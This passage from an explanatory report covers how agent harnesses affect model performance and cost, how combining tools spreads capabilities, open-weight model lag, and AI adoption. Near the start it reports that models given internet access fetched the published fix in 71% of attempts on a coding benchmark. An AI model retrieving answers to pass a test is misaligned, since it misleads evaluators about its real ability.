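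Liu and Han chose three harnesses that are in everyday use. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and very short instructions. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for searching and editing files, much longer instructions, and automatic summaries of long conversations. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and also ran four of the seven on 445 other tasks. The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

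On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On the larger set, Liu and Han made 12 comparisons between two harnesses with the same model, and in eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and Liu and Han could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points.

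The four comparisons without such a limit all involve OpenCode and one of two Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when its output reached the length limit. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the length limit, and 33 of those failed. Raising the length limit seemed to help, but the improvement was too small to be certain.

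Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, solving 27 of 45 in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20. The two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A company that chose OpenCode for its results with DeepSeek could be making a mistake if it used it with Qwen instead.

Cost varied more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not perform detectably better. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the harness that sends the least per call isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens overall.

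Dan and colleagues got similar results on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a different set of 642 programming tasks. They had corrected many of the tasks because the original tests rejected good solutions. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third harness, Pi, counting one attempt per task. GLM-5.3's scores differed by at most 0.9 points across the three harnesses, and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

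They then calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Almost all the rest, 65%, was variation between attempts at the same task.

These percentages make both the model and the harness look less important than they are. Suppose one harness solves 90% of tasks and another solves 96%. Most users would care about that difference, but it would explain only 1.4% of the variation in individual outcomes, because both harnesses solve most tasks and fail some. The ratio between the two shares is more informative, and the model's share was nine times the harness's.

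Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 7.8 in their own study, but about 0.2 when applied to the nine scores in Dan and colleagues' later study. The harnesses in the later study were all working products, and one of the three models was clearly weaker than the other two. A buyer can't infer much from either ratio about a different set of models and harnesses.

There is less evidence outside programming, but it also points toward small differences. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A task might require an agent to search company filings and produce a spreadsheet and slides. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three harnesses, three times each. Claude's average scores ranged from 52.9 to 53.2 and GPT-5.2's from 54.5 to 56.7. GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per task in the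 fastest harness and 30 in the slowest.

### Whether better models need the harness less

If a harness makes up for a model's weaknesses, its contribution should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this from published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 5.5 points more when both used the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

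These scores came from a public leaderboard, so Hu and colleagues also tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models themselves, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 bug repairs, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

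On more open-ended work, the stronger models gained more. One of the tests, ProgramBench, requires an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. OpenCode did not reliably help the weaker models on this test. It raised the scores of the two strongest models on the full set of 200 tasks, from 42.9 to 51.7 for Qwen3.7-Max and from 45.1 to 52.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

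Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot use a complicated harness well, while a strong one can fix a small bug without much help. They add that developers may have trained recent models on bug repair because it is a popular test. Both explanations are plausible. Either way, anyone who predicts that better models will make harnesses unnecessary has to say for which tasks, because a harness that no longer helps with small repairs may still help with building a whole program.

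### Why the studies disagree

Many published comparisons run each combination only once, but a difference between harnesses can be significant in one run and not over several. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on the larger set with each of the three harnesses. In the first run, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was no longer significant.

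Small sets of tasks make this worse. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. OpenCode's 2.7-point lead with the strongest Qwen model amounts to eight tasks out of 300, so it is hard to distinguish from no lead.

Some harnesses in a comparison may also have been better prepared than others. A harness needs connecting software, called an adapter, to run a particular test. Liu and Han point to a comparison of five harnesses by Zheng and colleagues, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A gap between two harnesses in such a study might only reflect a better adapter.

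A model trained on records from one harness may do worse in another. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to a different harness. This may help explain why no harness is best for every model.

How much a harness can add also depends on how difficult the tasks are. Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in every harness that Dan and colleagues tried, so no harness could have improved its score by more than 4 points. The minimal harness in Zhang and colleagues' study solved just over half of its tasks, which left much more room for improvement.

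The studies with repeated runs or large task sets suggest that switching between well-made harnesses usually changes a capable model's score by a few points. The effect can be much larger, mainly when a harness lacks something basic or suits a particular model badly. Anyone choosing a harness would do well to test it more than once with the model they intend to use, and to check the cost as well as the score.

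### Parts that get in each other's way

Adding parts to a harness can make it worse. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: tool use, instructions to plan, a working memory, instructions to reason in steps, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on questions that take several facts to answer.

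Tool use was by far the most valuable component. In a single pass through all the combinations, those with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. In ten repeats of the main combinations, tool use alone scored 0.233, higher than the 0.177 for all five components together. On average, instructions to plan lowered the score.

The best combination depended on the task and the model. On school mathematics problems, the same model did best with tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, getting 43% of answers correct, compared with 24% with all five components and 22% with tools alone. Llama 3.1 70B did better when reflection was added to tools, but using all five components was still worse than the best combination. Extra components made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, which scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with anywhere from one component to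 five. The tasks took at most four steps, so planning and memory had little chance to help.

Hu and colleagues similarly tested a harness's components separately on ProgramBench, with much stronger models and much longer tasks. Adding tools for reading and editing files to a bare command line raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points. Helper agents designed for the task raised it by 5.9, while general-purpose helpers lowered it. Compressing the conversation cut the text the model had to read by more than half but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries lost details that the model needed later. Switching on every component raised the score by 7.4 points, less than the 10.5 that the file tools and task-specific helpers would have given if their separate gains had added up.

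The helpers seem to have worked partly by changing how the agent explored. In one ProgramBench task, the agent had to recreate the program jq. With the plain harness, it ran the original 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it made three trial runs with the plain harness and 45 with the full one, and its score rose from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, but they make it easier to see how a harness can help without giving the model new information.

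*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) isolated this kind of effect by changing a single instruction. The agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, played unfamiliar video games whose rules it had to discover. The new instruction encouraged it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, but no advice. With the same model and tools, average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in the four versions tested.

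In another experiment, Rodionov had the script restart a lost game instead of relying on the agent to remember to do so, though the agent already knew the rule. This closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to an agent specially designed for these games. The improved versions also used more computation, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of the better procedure from that of the extra computation. On ordinary command-line tasks, the instruction to stop and report made little difference.

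### The arithmetic of long tasks

Many tasks require every step in a series to go right, so small error rates compound, and an assistant that is reliable at each step can still usually fail at the whole task. If it gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With 50 steps, that falls to about 8%.

A harness can improve this by checking and retrying each step, as it did with whole notes in the heating example. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry with the same 95% chance of success. The chance that a step succeeds is then:

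0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

Ten such steps all succeed with probability 0.988^10, or about 89%, so the check cuts the system's failure rate from 40% to about 11%.

If the same check ran only on the finished job and could trigger one repeat of all ten steps, the success rate would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 79%. Checking after every step requires more checks, but can catch an error before later steps build on it.

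The value of the check depends on how good the model already is:

| Success at each step | Ten steps, no check | Ten steps, check and one retry | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 21.5 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 75.3% | 40.4 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 88.6% | 28.8 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 97.9% | 7.5 |

The gain is small for a poor model, large for a fairly good one, and small again for an excellent one. This could explain both of Hu and colleagues' main findings. Strong models already repair bugs well, so improving the model would move it toward the last row of the table, where a better harness adds little. On a much harder job, such as writing a whole program, the same improvement might only move it from the first row to the second or third, where the harness adds more. Real harnesses do much more than check and retry, so the table illustrates a possible mechanism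 and does not predict actual scores.

These figures all assume that errors at different steps are independent. If they aren't, the success rate can be quite different. Suppose each of ten steps still fails 5% of the time, but all the failures happen in the same unusually difficult jobs. Then 95% of jobs succeed. If instead no job has more than one error, the failures spread over as many jobs as possible and only 50% succeed. The figure of 60% lies between these extremes. A real assistant may be closer to one or the other, depending on whether its mistakes are random slips or come from a few kinds of task that it can't do.

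As in the heating example, the figures also depend on a retry being independent of the first attempt. If half the errors the check catches would recur on every attempt, each step succeeds 96.9% of the time instead of 98.8%, and all ten steps succeed 73% of the time instead of 89%.

In Lau and colleagues' banking tests, repeated attempts at the same task were far from independent. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, produced acceptable work on 16% of tasks in an average run. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, it would succeed three times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks, but it did so on 13%. It could do some tasks almost every time and many hardly at all. For most of the other models, the best of three attempts was clearly better than a single one. Retrying helps most on tasks where the model already sometimes succeeds. Where a model fails because it lacks a fact or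 a method, a tool that supplies it is likely to help more than another attempt.

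## How combining tools changes who can obtain a capability

Actors have access to a capability if they could obtain it, and adopt it if they decide to use it. A bookkeeper who could set up an invoice-reading assistant this afternoon has access to one, even if she never does. Permission to use a model may not be enough to give her access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets people download its Kimi K3 model, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At four bits per parameter, the file would take up 1,400 gigabytes, 175 times the memory of an 8-gigabyte graphics card. The bookkeeper could download the file, but to run the model she would have to rent a much larger machine than her office computer or pay a company that already runs it.

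### The argument from cheap parts

A simple argument suggests that combining tools makes capabilities spread sooner:

1. People can rent or download the parts.
2. Joining the parts takes far less money and skill than making them.
3. The joined system can do something that none of its parts can do.
4. Once one person has a working assembly, others can copy it as code and text.

Therefore, a capability that comes from joining parts reaches many actors soon after the parts exist.

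Current prices support the first premise. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). At those rates, the model's share of the five-turn heating note would cost less than six cents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task.

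Combining AI tools takes few resources, and so does some of the work of adapting a model to use them. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) describes training three small open-weight models to write better tool calls, using 4,000 examples and a single T4, a modest graphics processor. The share of correct calls rose from 6.1% to 71.1% for the best model and from 1.0% to 22.0% for the worst. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the models might do worse with unfamiliar tools. Even at 71.1%, five independent calls would all be correct only 18% of the time.

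The heating note illustrates the third premise, since the chatbot, the knowledge engine or the image generator could not have produced the illustrated page alone. The premise does not hold for every combination, because some added components lower a system's score, as happened in the tests of planning instructions.

The fourth premise is true of gstack, whose roles are text files, and of any harness with a free licence. But a copy does not include components that the owner keeps private. For example, a copy of the heating charity's program without its efficiency table would stop at step 2.

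### What the premises leave out

The premises suggest that a capability can spread soon after someone first combines the parts into a working system, but that may happen long after the parts exist, so the premises do not quite establish the conclusion. For example, someone had to think of the instruction that raised scores in Rodionov's video games, even though anyone with the same agent could have written it.

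Knowing what to build may be the scarce skill. The blogger solresol, who admits to a poor forecasting record, expects new capabilities to appear first in specialist systems with elaborate harnesses, then in general models, and only later in open-weight models and on ordinary office hardware. If that is right, combining tools gives early access mainly to specialists.

Only one person has to discover a recipe for combining tools if that person publishes it. This point applies well to free harnesses but poorly to recipes that companies keep secret. A published recipe can also be hard to adapt. A firm that copies an invoice assistant still has to know which of its own invoices are unusual, and it may not find out until the assistant has handled some of them badly.

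Another objection is that the most important part may belong to a company that can withdraw it. When OpenAI ended ChatGPT plugins, anyone who had built a business on one had to rebuild it. A company can also withhold a model from the start. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its skill at computer security. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model with comparable strengths in that field appeared about five months later.

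An assistant's owner can reduce the risk of losing access to a model by making the model replaceable. Willison's command-line program, for example, can send requests to any service that follows OpenAI's format, so switching to Kimi required a new address, a key and a model name. The assistant may perform worse with the replacement, as HuggingGPT did when Vicuna was its controlling model. But if the replacement is open-weight, its developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. An owner who loses a closed model therefore probably loses some months of progress rather than the whole capability, as long as developers keep publishing strong open-weight models.

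### The access effect and the performance effect

Combining tools may help the leading companies as much as everyone else. A model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps with this objection. It covers the cost of training, which falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

In the model, an actor spends an amount *i* on computation. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* that buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of the training methods determines the performance *p* that those operations produce, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Putting the two together gives:

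*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions rise over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given amount of money also buys better performance, so an actor that already spends a lot can reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

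Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large developer is the first to train a model with some new capability. As training costs fall, the company can train one too, and eventually so can the individual. By then, the large developer has a much better model, so the three still rank in the same order even though they all have access to the original capability.

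Open-weight models have followed this pattern. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so leaders gain almost nothing by spending more on that task, and followers can catch up. Many tools have such a ceiling. For example, a rich company's calculator divides no more accurately than the heating charity's. Combining tools should therefore narrow the gap between actors more when a tool does the difficult part of a task than when the model does. The programming studies are consistent with this, since a better harness tended to help strong models less on small repairs but more on writing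 whole programs.

Two of the model's simplifications understate the leaders' advantage. The model treats budgets as fixed, but the largest real budgets grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Leaders also keep some methods secret. In 2019, OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none for GPT-4.

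A third simplification has the opposite effect. In the basic model, actors can use only AI models they have trained themselves, but most people who build assistants rent or download one. For them, the relevant cost is the price of using a model, and the delay depends on when its developer decides to offer it.

### How much waiting an addition could save

To illustrate the two effects, suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, the cost halves every year, and an actor has $10 million. The actor has to wait until the cost falls tenfold, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 years.

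Now suppose the actor can add a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The actor then needs to train only a $20 million model, and the cost falls to $10 million in 1.0 year. In general, if the capability costs *C*, the budget is *B*, the gain is *G* and the cost halves every *h* years, the wait is:

*h* × log₂(*C* / (*G* × *B*))

If the result is negative, the actor does not have to wait at all.

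| Gain from the addition | Wait with $10 million (years) | Wait with $1 million (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

A fivefold gain shortens each actor's wait by 2.3 years, whatever its budget. The wait shortens by less if costs fall faster. Pilz and colleagues mention that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, which corresponds to costs halving about every seven months. At that rate, the actor with $10 million would wait 2.0 years without the tool and 0.6 years with it, a saving of 1.4 years.

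The leader can also add the tool to its $100 million model today and get the performance of a $500 million model. The smaller actor, also using the tool, will need 3.3 years to match that. The tool gives the smaller actor the original capability 2.3 years sooner, but does not bring it any closer to the leader. That gap may matter if the smaller actor is competing with the leader, as in trading shares, but not if it only needs a task done correctly, such as preparing an invoice.

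The example also leaves out the cost of running the system, which was very high for the programming agent in Davidson and colleagues' survey. An actor could obtain a capability early this way but afford very little use of it.

### Why gains on tests may not shorten the wait

A compute-equivalent gain applies to one test, but a useful capability usually needs several skills, and an actor has to wait until the last of them is available. Suppose that preparing a company's accounts requires both arithmetic and judgement about unusual transactions, and that the actor with $10 million would have to wait 3.3 years for a model good enough at either. A calculator with a gain of 5 cuts the wait for arithmetic to 1.0 year but doesn't improve judgement, so the actor still has to wait 3.3 years to prepare the accounts.

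A tool's average gain on a test can also understate how much it helps a particular actor. An actor who lacked only arithmetic would gain the capability as soon as they had the calculator, because it does not get sums wrong. In both cases, knowing which skill the actor lacks and whether any tool supplies it would be more useful than knowing the average gain.

Tests with public questions can also overstate how capable the cheaper parts are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open-weight and closed models on 17 tests. It put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained open-weight models on material close to the public questions, though the two sets of tests might also measure different skills. Someone who chose an open-weight model by its scores on public questions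 could find it several months further behind than expected.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models lag behind the leading models, which matters most to people who cannot depend on a rented model, such as staff at a clinic that is not allowed to send patients' notes outside the clinic. People who can rent a leading model don't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

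*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

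The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer.

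Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in a similar analysis in October 2025. The gap can be wider on individual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at computer security matched the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier.

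None of this shows the gap steadily closing. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. The two used different indexes from the same company, so the comparison is not exact, but the forecast was too optimistic. A lag of three to ten months is still short compared with the years a small actor would need to be able to train such a model.

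These figures cover models of any size, including those too large for a home computer. The best evidence on smaller models is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns, in text reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, that developers are more likely to have tuned small models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

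### Small models on ordinary computers

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how much a harness can improve models that a person can run at home. Hao Wang and Ting Huang conducted both studies, wrote the tasks, and built Mingbird, the harness that did best in both, so its exact lead deserves some caution.

In the earlier study, *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote 18 tasks, such as reviewing scientific literature, fixing a bug, cleaning a dataset and planning a course. Each came with a folder of files. A program scored the finished files from 0 to 1, ignoring anything the model said about them. Wang and Huang tested Mingbird and three other harnesses (goose, OpenCode and agent-mini), each with four open-weight models of about 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters, for a total of 288 runs.

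The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in goose, the next best harness. Its score in Mingbird was also higher than the 0.679 that the 35-billion-parameter model averaged in goose. But the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.876 in Mingbird and 0.801 in goose, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other harnesses mostly failed with the smallest model because it stopped too early. In 53 of their 54 runs, it stopped within two minutes, though it had at least 90 minutes, and 31 of the runs scored zero. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks the folder and makes the model continue if a file is missing. In a separate experiment, switching off most of these checks lowered the average score from 0.861 to 0.710. Telling the model to check its own work did not noticeably narrow the gap between the other harnesses and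 Mingbird.

The second study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), concentrated on the smallest models. It tested four models that fit on one 8-gigabyte graphics card, using five harnesses and 18 new tasks of the same kinds. Wang and Huang switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave a run no points if it exceeded its time limit. The average scores were as follows, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

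| Harness | 0.75 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.762 | 0.968 |
| pi | 0.172 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| goose | 0.186 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.718 |
| OpenCode | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.150 |

These differences are far larger than the few points that usually separate good harnesses running a capable model. mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code with larger models, but it scored 0.150 with the best model here, mainly because the model kept breaking the harness's rules for formatting replies. Someone who tried a small model only in that harness might conclude that the model could not do the work at all.

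In 127 of the 357 usable runs, the model produced none of the files the task required, and 85 of those runs ended normally, which made the failure easy to miss. In one run with pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder using a file path that did not work on Windows. It got an error message but kept repeating the request, 274 times in all, until its context was full. The same model also began repeating itself on this task in Mingbird, but the harness blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the context, and the model then scored 0.786.

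The two studies reach different conclusions about why Mingbird works. In the second, switching off all the checks on finished work made no clear difference at any model size. Switching off a rule against repeated calls lowered the smallest model's average by 0.411, and on eight tasks the model produced a required file only when the rule was on. But results with this model vary a lot. Mingbird averaged 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 with it in three rounds with the same settings, though its lead over goose varied less.

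Mingbird's advantage was smaller on tasks that other researchers had written. τ²-bench tests whether an agent can serve a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company while following the company's rules. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, Mingbird succeeded on 85.6% of 278 tasks, OpenCode on 73.7%, and the simple agent included with the test on 79.1%. On the shop and airline tasks alone, Mingbird's lead over the simple agent could have been due to chance.

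These results partly support the argument from cheap parts. A person with an 8-gigabyte graphics card can download both a model and a harness, and the right harness can turn a model that usually produces nothing into one that often finishes a short office task. The results also support the objection that few people know what to build, because popular harnesses did badly with the smallest models. Even Mingbird's designers had trouble improving it. When Wang and Huang compared versions on nine tasks using the 2-billion-parameter model, a newer release with many added features averaged 0.788, while the old one averaged 0.914.

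## How quickly combined tools come into actual use

A bookkeeper with access to an invoice-reading assistant may still be typing in invoices by hand a year later. Her employer might forbid the assistant, or she might not have time to learn a new way of working. People disagree about how long such delays last, partly because they measure use in different ways.

### Why use might lag behind ability

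In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an influential account of these delays, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation is the development of products that use the method, such as a code editor with a built-in model. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption grows, and it often requires organisations, laws and norms to change.

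Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan lists benchmarks for methods, trials of how much users benefit for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the last stage. A harness's score on a bug-repair benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how many firms use agents to repair bugs.

The argument that use will lag well behind ability goes roughly like this:

1. A capability affects the economy only when people use it in their work.
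2. To use it for important work, people have to learn where it fails, and organisations have to change who does what.
3. People and organisations make these changes slowly, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.
4. Better models do little to speed these changes up.

Narayanan concludes that AI's transformative effects will take decades. He compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

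Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Counts of adopters can mislead too. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

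The later use of thinking models partly supports the other side. It rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which combined models with a router that chose between them automatically, so users did not have to learn anything or change their habits.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. One possible difference is that an agent can help a firm adopt it, for example by writing a connection to an old database or drafting a new procedure, whereas an electric motor could not help rearrange the factory. But an agent can't make the firm's auditors accept the procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining bottlenecks are of this kind, and that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding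 it back.

### Why a standard connector might make use jump

If the bookkeeper's accounting software has an MCP server, she can connect it to her assistant and ask which invoices are overdue without anyone at her firm having to write code. When the vendor of a popular assistant offers the connection to all its users, thousands of firms can start using it in the same week.

How much delay a connector removes depends on the task. Staff can ask an assistant which invoices are overdue without changing how the office works. If the assistant is to pay the invoices, someone has to decide who approves each payment and who bears the loss from a wrong one, and a connector does not help with either decision.

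Some evidence suggests a jump in use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, which is close to a doubling every month. Calls more than doubled in August alone. Monthly calls to Resend, an email service for developers, also doubled from July to August. Railway, which hosts software, had more than six times as many daily MCP users in August as in July.

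The foundation promotes the standard and gives no absolute number for ChatGPT. Use can grow quickly from a small base and still be rare. If one ChatGPT user in 10,000 made MCP calls in January, and all the growth came from new users making calls at the same rate, only about 1% would have made them in August.

The number of users may also have grown much less than the number of calls. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a single request, such as help preparing for a meeting, can require separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Calls would grow 98-fold if there were seven times as many users, each making 3.5 times as many requests, with four calls per request instead of one. OpenAI was also expanding ChatGPT's connected tools over the same period, so the standard may not explain all of the growth. But the figures fit the idea that a vendor can raise use quickly by making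 connections easy to find.

### The productivity J-curve

A tool can be in wide use before it makes firms more productive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call one explanation the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology first has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and connect its systems. This work takes time but produces nothing the firm can sell, so output per employee dips before it rises, like the letter J.

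Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, who each prepare ten sets of accounts a year, or 1,000 in total. In the first year, eight of them work on the reorganisation, and the other 92 prepare 920 sets. In the second year, four are still reorganising, but the other 96 have become 5% faster and prepare 1,008. In the third year, all 100 are back at their usual work and 12% faster than at the start, so they prepare 1,120. The firm is 72 sets behind where it would have been without the new technology at the end of the second year, and 48 ahead at the end of the third.

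Part of the dip comes from how statisticians measure output. The eight employees created procedures that will be useful for years. If statisticians counted those procedures as an investment, as they do a new office building, the first year would look much better.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The lack of effect so far could be the bottom of a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, although the executives did not report a general dip. It could also mean that firms barely use AI, since the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

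The J-curve is hard to test early because it predicts disappointing results in the first years. A better test would compare firms that reorganised early with similar firms that did not. Most organisations that have introduced AI seem not to have reorganised much. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* survey in May 2026, 65% of employees at such organisations said AI had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

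### A study of 177,000 MCP tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines the tools that people publish for agents. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected candidates from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. After Stein removed duplicates and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, 19,388 servers remained of 73,338 candidates. They offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

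Claude then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with Claude 81% of the time. Claude also sorted the tools by subject, and the human labels matched its labels 78% of the time. The labellers often disagreed with one another about subject, so the finer divisions between subjects are less reliable.

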